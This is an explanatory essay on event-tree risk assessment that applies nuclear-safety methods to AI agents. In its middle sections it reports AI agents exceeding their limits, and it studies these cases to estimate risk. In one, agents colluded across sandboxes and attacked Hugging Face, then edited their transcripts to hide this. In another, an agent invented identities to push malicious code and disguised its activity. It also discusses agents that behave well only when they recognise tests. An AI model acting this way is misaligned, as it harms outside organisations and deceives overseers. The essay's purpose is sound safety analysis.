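The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long, so the estimate implies about one melt. Five cores melted in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate depends on what the analyst counts, for example accidents or melted cores.

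| What the analyst counts | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted in them | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus earlier partial melts at Fermi 1 (US, 1966) and Saint-Laurent (France, 1969 and 1980) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Water-cooled reactors in the US | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

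One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so a statistical test that assumes independent accidents should count them once. If the study's rate applied everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%, which is some evidence against that rate but not enough to reject it. At a typical modern estimate of 3 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance falls to about 2%.

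It may be unfair to judge American assessments by all three accidents. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design without a full containment building, and many assessments of other plants left out tsunamis because they covered only failures that began inside the plant. Without those two accidents, the record is one melt in about 5,000 US reactor-years, and the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time. But nearly every accident has some feature that would justify excluding it afterwards. An analyst who excludes each accident for its particular cause, but counts all the uneventful years at similar plants, will always find that the assessments were about right.

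In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected nuclear accidents of all kinds and ranked them by cost. They estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million had happened about 0.003 times per reactor-year since Chernobyl, or roughly once a year worldwide. They also estimated a 50% chance of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years, and of one as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

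Much of the apparent gap between these figures and a core damage frequency comes from the difference in units. Even odds of an accident within 10 to 20 years, across about 400 reactors, is one accident per 6,000 to 12,000 reactor-years. That is about two to three times the Reactor Safety Study's melt rate and close to the rate from simply counting three accidents. The 0.003 figure can't be compared with a core damage frequency, because an accident can cost $20 million without damaging a core. One objection to the approach is that it pools old and new designs and extrapolates the worst costs from two enormous accidents. Its advantage is that it includes accidents even if no analyst had drawn a path to them.

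An assessment can also identify the right accident paths but misestimate the total risk. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers worried about most. At Three Mile Island, a valve later stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

### Scoring near misses

Core melts are too rare for a regulator to use them to judge whether plants are safer this year than last. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its analysts examine events that plants report and calculate the probability that each one would have led to core damage.

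The scoring rule assigns a failure probability of 1 to anything that failed in the real event and keeps the ordinary failure probability for anything that worked or wasn't needed, because it might have failed. Suppose the plant in the earlier reactor example loses grid power and the generators start normally. The score is 0.002 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000. If the generators had failed and the operators had restored power in time, the score would have been 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10.

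The programme calls an event a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. When equipment was temporarily broken but caused no accident, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over that period. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator scored that condition at about six in a thousand.

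Adding up the scores overestimates how often accidents happen if the analyst scores each event from the furthest point it reached. The company's tree shows the size of the error.

| What happened to the attempt | Expected number a year | Score | Number × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocked it | 17.8 | 0.0052 | 0.093 |
| Reviewer refused it | 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Company restored the records | 1.98 | 0.05 | 0.099 |
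| Company lost the records for good | 0.10 | 1 | 0.104 |

The last column adds up to 0.30, almost three times the true figure of 0.104, because the analyst has counted much the same risk at each stage. To avoid this, the analyst picks one branch, counts every event that reaches it, and multiplies by the chance that everything from that point on fails. About 2.09 deletions a year reach the backups, and 2.09 × 0.05 gives 0.104 again.

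This also lets the company test its forecast sooner. It should expect about ten deletions to get past the guardrail and the reviewers in five years. If it sees 20, the earlier part of the tree is almost certainly wrong, since a correct tree would produce 20 or more less than 1% of the time. The company needs to test the backups separately, because successful restores are only weak evidence of whether backups fail 5% of the time.

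### A maintainer refuses malicious code

In July 2026 an agent came close to causing harm during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agents in the test were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one of them instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

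To score this, take the end state to be "the malicious code reaches people who use the project". The attempt happened, so its probability is 1. AISI had deliberately switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, which are guardrails against misuse, so that branch is also 1. Two uncertain branches remain:

**score = P(maintainer approves the code) × P(nobody removes it before users install it)**

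AISI gives no figure for either probability. If a maintainer would approve such code 20% of the time, and half of approved code reached users before anyone removed it, the score would be 10%. With 5% and 20%, the score would be 1%, and with 60% and 80%, 48%. Entering 0 for the maintainer's approval because this maintainer refused would make the score zero and hide how much depended on one person. The approval rate from Anthropic's tester study is a poor substitute, since a maintainer judging a stranger's contribution has more reason to be suspicious than someone clicking through prompts.

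The maintainer's term also has to cover more than one request. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. If each request had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 49%, and the score would rise from 10% to 24%. The true increase may be smaller, because a maintainer who had already caught one attempt would probably be harder to fool.

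AISI stopped every run within an hour of an alert about data leaving through an anonymity network, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, which had not been designed to watch the evaluation live. An analyst should therefore be cautious about crediting this monitoring as a safeguard in the event tree, because another agent might do the same damage without using that network. AISI concluded that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

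The exercise consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate precursors. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

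The figure of 10 in 122 is also not a rate for agents in ordinary use, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns. The agents had open internet access, the classifiers were off, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. An analyst could use these runs to estimate propensity for that kind of opportunity. To estimate a rate for deployment, the analyst would also need to know how often the same conditions arise in practice and how many attempts the classifiers would stop.

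### Why incident reports overstate barrier failures

Bouke's audit covers 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let an action take effect outside the agent's approved limits. Nineteen involved open network access from a supposedly isolated environment, and some also involved exposed passwords or a test target that shared its name or address with a real system.

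An analyst can't conclude from this that barriers fail 20 times in 22, because a successful attempt is much more likely than a blocked one to be investigated and reported. Suppose agents make 1,000 out-of-scope attempts and the barriers block 950, a failure rate of 5%. If companies publish 20 of the 50 successes and none of the blocked attempts, a reader will find 20 incidents, and the barriers will have failed in all of them. The two exceptions in Bouke's audit don't correct for this selection bias, because they were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox.

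The figure for open network access has a similar weakness. Open network access may well have contributed to most of the 19 incidents, but an analyst can't estimate how much it raises the risk without knowing how many uneventful runs also had it. If 86% of all runs had it, one would expect about 19 of the 22 incidents to have it even if it made no difference. A company could check by comparing the incidents with a random sample of uneventful runs from the same period.

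The settings are also unrepresentative. Eighteen of the incidents happened in evaluations or internal tests, three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services, and only one, the deletion of a production database, in deployment. This probably reflects who was looking and who published more than where agents cause trouble. Reports also arrive late. In one case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI didn't detect it until 11 August, and the public didn't learn of it until 24 September.

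Some of the audit's categories are uncertain too. Bouke recorded that agents kept going instead of stopping in 13 of the incidents, and that six involved tasks the agent couldn't complete within its limits. A second reader classified the same reports independently. The two readers agreed on whether the agent stopped in 77% of cases, and on whether the task was possible in 55%. In most of the disagreements about whether the task was possible, one reader inferred an answer and the other recorded "unknown".

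Evaluations can avoid the selection effect because the researchers see every run, but few published evaluations provide the data needed for an event tree. Twenty-three distinguished blocked attempts from those that took effect, and only 11 of them did so fully. An analyst using those 11 would still have to check whether the barriers tested resembled the ones in use. Bouke found no evaluation that recorded everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over repeated attempts.

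### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest incident in the audit is also one of the best documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them from affecting anything outside. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

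The agents were also mostly meant to be isolated from one another. OpenAI let them install software through an internal package server, and they found they could leave messages for each other there. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, agents used login details they had found exposed online, and other weaknesses, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

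The known facts fit on a tree with six branches. The last column is a judgement about what an analyst would have drawn before the events.

| Branch | What happened | In an earlier tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent finish the task within its limits? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Perhaps not, if the analyst assumed that every task had a solution |
| If not, does it stop? | Agents rarely gave up | Perhaps, as part of propensity |
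| Do the agents stay isolated from one another? | About 1,200 used a shared message board | Probably not |
| Do staff act on warnings? | They investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue | Perhaps an alarm, but not a mistaken decision after it |
| Does the sandbox hold? | Agents reached the internet through a flaw nobody had known about | Yes |
| Do other organisations' defences hold? | About 700 agents joined the attack, and some got in | Probably not, if the tree ended at the sandbox |

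OpenAI had several precursors to work from before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that agents had already used the package server to communicate in May, and that they compromised it in early July and caused an outage. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Still, the missing branches are easy to name afterwards, and Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows that the attack surprised even someone who worked on the investigation.

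Precursor scoring would have changed the tree after the first of these events. Isolation between agents had failed, so the analyst would have set its failure probability to 1 for that event and considered what could happen if agents could share discoveries. The score might still have been low, because the sandbox was holding. After 27 June the analyst would also have had a real case in which people received a warning and carried on, which would have counted as a success under a branch labelled "monitoring detects the problem".

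The missing branch for isolation affects the arithmetic most. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outside company. The expected number of attackers would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. A tree with those numbers would have shown that an attack was likely, but it would have put the chance of 700 attackers at practically zero. In the real incident, about 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, because one agent's discovery was available to all the others. The board was a shared cause, as the flood was at Fukushima.

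Bouke gives bounds that hold regardless of what the agents have in common. If each of N agents has probability F of escaping its limits, the probability that at least one escapes lies between F and N × F (or 1, if N × F is larger). An analyst assessing a large evaluation could treat the whole batch of agents as the unit of exposure, estimate the probability that any of them escapes, and count how many others follow as part of the consequences. Counting 700 incidents here would greatly overstate how often such evaluations go wrong.

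The propensity also depended on how much reasoning effort OpenAI allowed the models, a setting that an analyst might overlook. OpenAI plotted use of the message board against this setting. On Bouke's reading of the graph, use was about zero at the three lowest of seven levels and rose to about 7% at the highest. An analyst who tested only at low effort could have seen no attempts and estimated a propensity close to zero. The METR investigation also found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope, so written limits were not enough to prevent it.

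### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes OpenAI's finding that only 22% of the tasks were unsolved, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This allows a proper comparison between the two types of task because the number of each is known.

Let D be the number of tasks that agents discussed. Then 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks came up on the board, and 0.07D of the other 700. Dividing the two shares gives:

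**(0.93D / 198) ÷ (0.07D / 700) = 47**

The number of tasks agents discussed, D, cancels out, so it doesn't affect the ratio. If agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%). Since OpenAI rounded the 93%, the ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

The ratio compares tasks, not attempts, so it does not mean that an agent facing an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to use the board on each try. Agents that can't finish a task presumably keep trying for longer and get more chances to use the board. "Unsolved" also means only that no model had succeeded, so some of these tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. Discussing a task on the board is also not the same as attacking Hugging Face.

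Even so, a difference this large is a good reason to give impossible tasks their own row in an agent tree. Suppose the ratio of 47 held in another evaluation where only 2% of tasks were unsolvable, instead of 22%. The overall rate of such discussions per task would be about a sixth of the rate in OpenAI's test:

(0.02 × 47 + 0.98) / (0.22 × 47 + 0.78) = 0.17

An analyst who applied OpenAI's average to that evaluation would overestimate the rate by a factor of six. Removing the impossible tasks before launch would take less work than adding most barriers, though people can't always tell which ones are impossible.

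### What logs and reports must record

An analyst can place an incident on a tree only if somebody kept the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the causes of agent incidents into three kinds: the system, such as its training data; the context, such as a planted instruction; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. The Hugging Face incident had all three. OpenAI blamed the models' persistence, the impossible tasks and the messages between agents. The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI scored them. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, which it never did, and edited them to hide what they had done.

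To tell such causes apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, including the agent's written reasoning, so the paper recommends that companies keep it and give it to investigators on request. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says outside investigators should also be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For this incident, OpenAI limited METR's review (METR, 2026) to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed were from 7 July or later.

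In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (technical standards), CISA (civilian cybersecurity) and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. It defines a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies ask organisations to share information about both with the government.

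Several of the practices would help someone check an event tree. Organisations should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that agents can't access, and preserve rejected actions and tool calls. People should verify the key facts, and any model used to help them should come from a different family than the model under investigation. Before restarting, operators should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

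The definition doesn't match the company's tree exactly, because "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. A deletion caused by a planted instruction would not be a control incident, even though the company would lose the same records. If the company reported only control incidents, it would leave out one of its three trees. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm criticises the same exclusion. He also notes that the practices' list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. Logs on the receiving system are useful evidence because the agent doesn't write them.

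The following list combines these proposals with Bouke's and arranges them by the part of the tree they inform.

| Part of the tree | What to record |
|---|---|
| Opportunities | All runs, including uneventful ones, and whether the agent could complete each task within its limits |
| Propensity | Every attempt, including blocked ones, and whether the agent tried to stop |
| Barriers | Which were active, which checked the action, and what each decided |
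| Shared causes | The number of agents, the accounts they shared, and any way they could communicate |
| Recovery | When the event happened, when somebody noticed, and what they could restore |

Incident reporting is least likely to fill the first row. The October practices call for preserving rejected actions as far as investigators need them for an incident. A company could follow that advice and still discard the blocked attempts from every run in which nothing went wrong. It would then have detailed accounts of its incidents but could not calculate how often its barriers work. The company could estimate the missing totals by keeping a random sample of ordinary runs, including their blocked attempts.

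## Objections to event-tree assessment and the replies

Event-tree assessment has had serious critics since the Reactor Safety Study came out. Some say that a tree omits the accidents nobody imagined, or that accidents don't happen as chains of failures. Others doubt that software has a failure rate, that anyone can verify a very small probability, or that decision-makers will use the result honestly. All of these objections have some force against reactor assessments, and most are stronger against agent assessments.

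### Accidents that nobody drew

If the analyst overlooked the most likely path to an accident, the total risk estimate could be far too low even if every number in the tree were right. Estimating the branches more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the Reactor Safety Study after a congressional committee chairman expressed misgivings about it. The group included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted that it is "conceptually impossible" for a tree to be complete in a mathematical sense. They saw the practical question as whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They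 counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

By that standard, the study had held up so far. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new accident path that doubled the estimate. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a melt, and if the study had missed many important paths, warning signs should have begun to appear. The reviewers could name only one possible warning sign, the Browns Ferry fire. Some of them concluded that the missing paths would multiply the total by a small factor at most. But Frank von Hippel, another physicist in the group, doubted that analysts could apply the method to something as complex as a reactor and be confident that melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could show.

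The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of melt frequency was too high or too low. It could have been too high because the study used some of the regulator's cautious assumptions and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. It could have been too low because the study treated common-cause failures poorly, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They were sure only that the study's factor-of-five uncertainty was too small. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

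*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a pro-industry paper that draws on reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk and, at worst, understated it by a factor of less than four. Accidents have since occurred at about three times the rate the study estimated, which is consistent with that limit, but three accidents are too few to confirm it.

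The problem is harder for general-purpose AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that reactor and aerospace engineers can specify and bound how their systems fail, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody can list in advance. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts about catastrophic misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control. If the scenarios cover only part of the risk, the total is a lower bound, which can help people compare defences but can't show that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues also found no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Several of them build risk models themselves, so they have little reason to exaggerate these limits.

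The company in the database example has a narrower question. Every path to its worst end state must include a command that destroys records, and the company can log those commands whatever caused them. The analyst can therefore estimate how often unforeseen causes arise, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's:

**chance that the next attempt has a new cause ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / number of attempts recorded**

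Suppose the company sorts 60 attempted deletions recorded over three years by cause, and six causes appear only once. The chance that the next attempt has a new cause is then about 10%, so the company should expect about two such attempts among next year's 20. If the guardrail and the reviewers missed both, and the backups failed 5% of the time, these attempts would add 0.1 permanent losses a year, roughly doubling the forecast of 0.104.

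This estimate assumes that next year's work will resemble the last three years', and it misses any deletion that leaves no log entry. It also requires one place where the company can observe every path. A company estimating how often its agents cause serious harm of any kind would have no such place, so the completeness objection is much more damaging to that assessment than to one about a single database.

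### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from the structure of a system, and that better parts won't prevent them. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways that its operators don't expect and can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. If a system has both properties, he argued, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

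Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that an accident can happen even if no part fails. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the sensors in the lander's legs sent a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which the software registered as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software each behaved as designed. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software's written requirements didn't include ignoring them.

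Something similar could happen to the company's database:

- A migration tool, which moves records to a new layout, labels every table "temporary" until it has finished.
- The guardrail and the reviewers approve the deletion of temporary tables.
- The backup system skips temporary tables and keeps its older copies for seven days.

Suppose that for the last three days of a ten-day migration, the live customer records are in a table labelled "temporary", with no backup. A developer asks the agent to clear out temporary tables, and it permanently deletes the records, even though every part has followed its specification. If the company runs four such migrations a year and a developer requests a clean-up in the last three days of one in 20, this path alone causes an average of 0.2 losses a year, twice the company's forecast.

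Leveson's method for finding such accidents is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The analyst then uses four standard prompts to identify how each command could be unsafe.

| How a command could be unsafe | Example with a command to delete a table |
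|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The agent leaves a leaked copy of customer records online |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | The agent deletes a "temporary" table that holds the live records |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old table before the new copy is complete |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps deleting after it has removed the rows it was asked to remove |

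Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might happen. For the second row, the analyst asks what the agent knew about the table and what information would have corrected its mistake. These questions lead the analyst to the misleading label without having to imagine a broken part. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI company's release process. In its example, an automatic check approves a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions, and the person who could overrule the check acts too late.

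Defenders of event trees can reply that a tree can represent such a path once somebody has found it. Even a barrier that works as specified counts as failed if it doesn't stop the harm. The analyst gives the migration accident its own tree, with an initiating frequency of 0.2 a year and a failure probability of 1 at every later branch. Lewis and colleagues gave a similar reply about accidents that combine failures from several trees. They saw no obstacle in principle, because the Reactor Safety Study had found some of these accidents.

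Unlike event trees, STPA produces no frequencies. It can show the company that the migration accident is possible, but not whether to expect it once in five years or once in 5,000. Perrow's argument has the same limitation, since an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be very rare. The company can benefit from both methods by using STPA to find accident paths and event trees to compare them.

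Event trees handle gradual changes and feedback badly. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a real valve may leak instead of being open or closed, and that fires vary in size and in how soon someone puts them out. Jackson and colleagues add that most AI risk models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, although in practice each side reacts to the other. The objection about feedback applies strongly to AI agents because they also react, for example by looking for another route when blocked.

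Perrow's idea of tight coupling also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on finding the path to the accident. If the database kept every deleted table for 30 days before erasing it, the company would have time to notice the mistake, whatever had caused it.

### Software has no fixed failure rate

Reactor analysts can give a pump a failure rate because thousands of similar pumps have worn out or jammed at a roughly steady pace. Software doesn't wear out, and a flaw in an ordinary program causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives, and only then. Agents are less predictable than ordinary programs, but their behaviour also depends on the situation. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its developer may replace the model next month. On this view, a propensity of 1% isn't a property of the agent.

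The usual reply is that the 1% describes the agent together with its work. Like the earlier sum over types of opportunity, it weights the agent's propensity in each situation by how often that situation arises. This works even for a program with no randomness, which either always fails or never fails in a given situation. The figure is then the share of opportunities that trigger the flaw. Data on pumps must also match the situation. Lewis and colleagues questioned whether failure records from ordinary industrial use would apply under the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

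The reply fails if somebody chooses the situations. Suppose 1% of the planted instructions in a test set are written in one unusual style, and an agent obeys 50% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It obeys about 0.6% overall, but an attacker who discovers that style will succeed half the time. In Touzet and colleagues' example of a filter for fraudulent emails, the attacker learns from the first 100 failures, so the 101st attempt is harder to stop, and a model that treats all the attempts as alike will underestimate the risk. For planted instructions, the company should therefore use the agent's propensity to obey the best attacks the company can find, not the average over a mixed set.

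It also fails if the agent can tell tests from real work. Suppose it recognises a share r of n tests and always behaves well in those. Only n × (1 − r) tests then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If the company ran 300 tests without an attempt and the agent recognised 80% of them, only 60 would count, and the rule of three would put the upper bound at 5% instead of 1%. If the agent recognised them all, none would count. The company rarely knows r. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held raised this concern, and Touzet and colleagues warn that models might routinely hide what they can do. Counting blocked attempts in real sessions avoids part of the problem, because those sessions are not tests.

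Another objection is that an event tree built for one version of an agent may not apply after an update. The Reactor Safety Study extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Lewis and colleagues noted that one of the two had an automatic pump shutdown, which many other reactors lacked, that cut the calculated chance of a melt in one kind of accident by a factor of ten. A small update to an agent could matter as much.

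An analyst can give old evidence less weight instead of discarding it. Under the earlier beta prior (a = 1, b = 199), the mean propensity after 300 tests without an attempt was 1/500, or 0.2%. If the agent has changed since, the analyst might count those 300 tests as 150, which gives 1/350, or 0.29%. The analyst has to judge how much to discount the old tests, and can only check whether the discount was large enough by running new ones.

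Defining propensity over a mix of situations seems sound for accidental deletions by one version of an agent doing steady work. The definition is much weaker for planted instructions, and it can't support any figure for an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test.

### Failures too rare to test for

Two 1993 papers examined how much testing it would take to verify the reliability that engineers claim for critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered targets like aviation's one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten this to about 340 years.

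Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at the question from the other side and asked how much confidence a record without failures should give. For an agent with a flat prior, the answer is:

**P(no attempts in the next m opportunities, after n without one) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

After 300 tests without an attempt, the chance of another 300 without one is 301/601, or about 50%. In general, a clean record has a roughly even chance of lasting as long again. The larger company has 2,000 opportunities a year, so its agent has a 301/2,301, or 13%, chance of making no attempts in a year. To be 99% confident of a year without attempts, the company would need about 198,000 tests with no attempts. Strong earlier evidence would reduce that number, but it is hard to find for a new agent.

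Defenders reply that nobody needs to test the very low combined probability directly. If three barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, their failure probabilities multiply to one in a billion, and about 3,000 tests of each barrier without a failure would support the separate figures. Butler and Finelli anticipated this argument. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and testing for independence is as hard as testing the whole system. If a shared cause defeated all three barriers once in a million times, they would fail together 1,000 times as often as calculated, and the 3,000 tests would almost certainly not reveal the shared cause.

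Lewis and colleagues found a calculation in the Reactor Safety Study that shows how much a small probability can depend on one modelling choice. The study estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all three, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The study took the square root of the product of these two results and arrived at 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher.

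They preferred to give a range, or to use operating data where possible. During a test at a German reactor, staff had found the whole shutdown system inoperable. This was one such failure in 659 reactor-years worldwide. With monthly tests, a fault would last about two weeks on average, or 1/26 of a year, before someone found it. The chance that the system would be out of action when needed was therefore about (1/659) × (1/26), or 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the study's figure.

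Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg generalised the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it, and the argument might contain a mistake. Writing A for "the argument is sound", the full probability of an accident is:

**P(accident) = P(accident, given A) × P(A) + P(accident, given not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose an assessment puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one assessment in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and in those cases the true chance is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the chance of disaster, which is 1,000 times the assessment's own figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong. Errors can go in either direction, but a probability near zero has much more room to rise than to fall.

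The company can apply the same formula to its decision. After it removes unneeded credentials and improves its backups, it expects 0.0021 permanent losses a year, well below its limit of 0.02. But suppose the analyst is wrong to assume that the agent's credential can't also delete the backups. All the deletions that reach the backups would then be permanent, and the company would lose records 0.21 times a year. If there is a 5% chance of this mistake, the expected losses are:

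0.95 × 0.0021 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.0125 a year

This is six times the original estimate but still below the limit. The company would exceed the limit if the chance of the mistake were above about 9%. Checking the credential's settings would therefore be far more useful than another thousand tests of the guardrail.

A defender of event trees could correctly reply that this calculation is itself a small event tree, with a branch for whether the analyst was right. But somebody still has to estimate the chance of a mistake and its effect, and there is little evidence for estimating these when nobody has imagined the mistake. The objection is most serious for catastrophic harms, where an acceptable frequency might be one in a million per year or less. It is less serious for a company that accepts one loss in 50 years, because the company can test much of what it needs to know.

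### What people do with the number

Readers tend to remember a figure and forget its qualifications, and people with a stake in the answer can favour the figure that suits them. The physicist Richard Feynman found this at NASA when he served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

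Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight implies a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight implies a chance of 1 in 4,000, so a loss within 25 flights was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

Feynman also reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were treating a goal as an estimate. They didn't get their figure from an event tree, and an honestly built one would have cast doubt on it, so the case is better evidence about the misuse of numbers than about the method.

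The Reactor Safety Study is a more direct example. According to the American Nuclear Society, a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission wondered before the study began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" When it came out, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary, the part most people read, understated both the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. They also called the main report "inscrutable" because readers couldn't follow a calculation from start to finish, which had prevented proper review.

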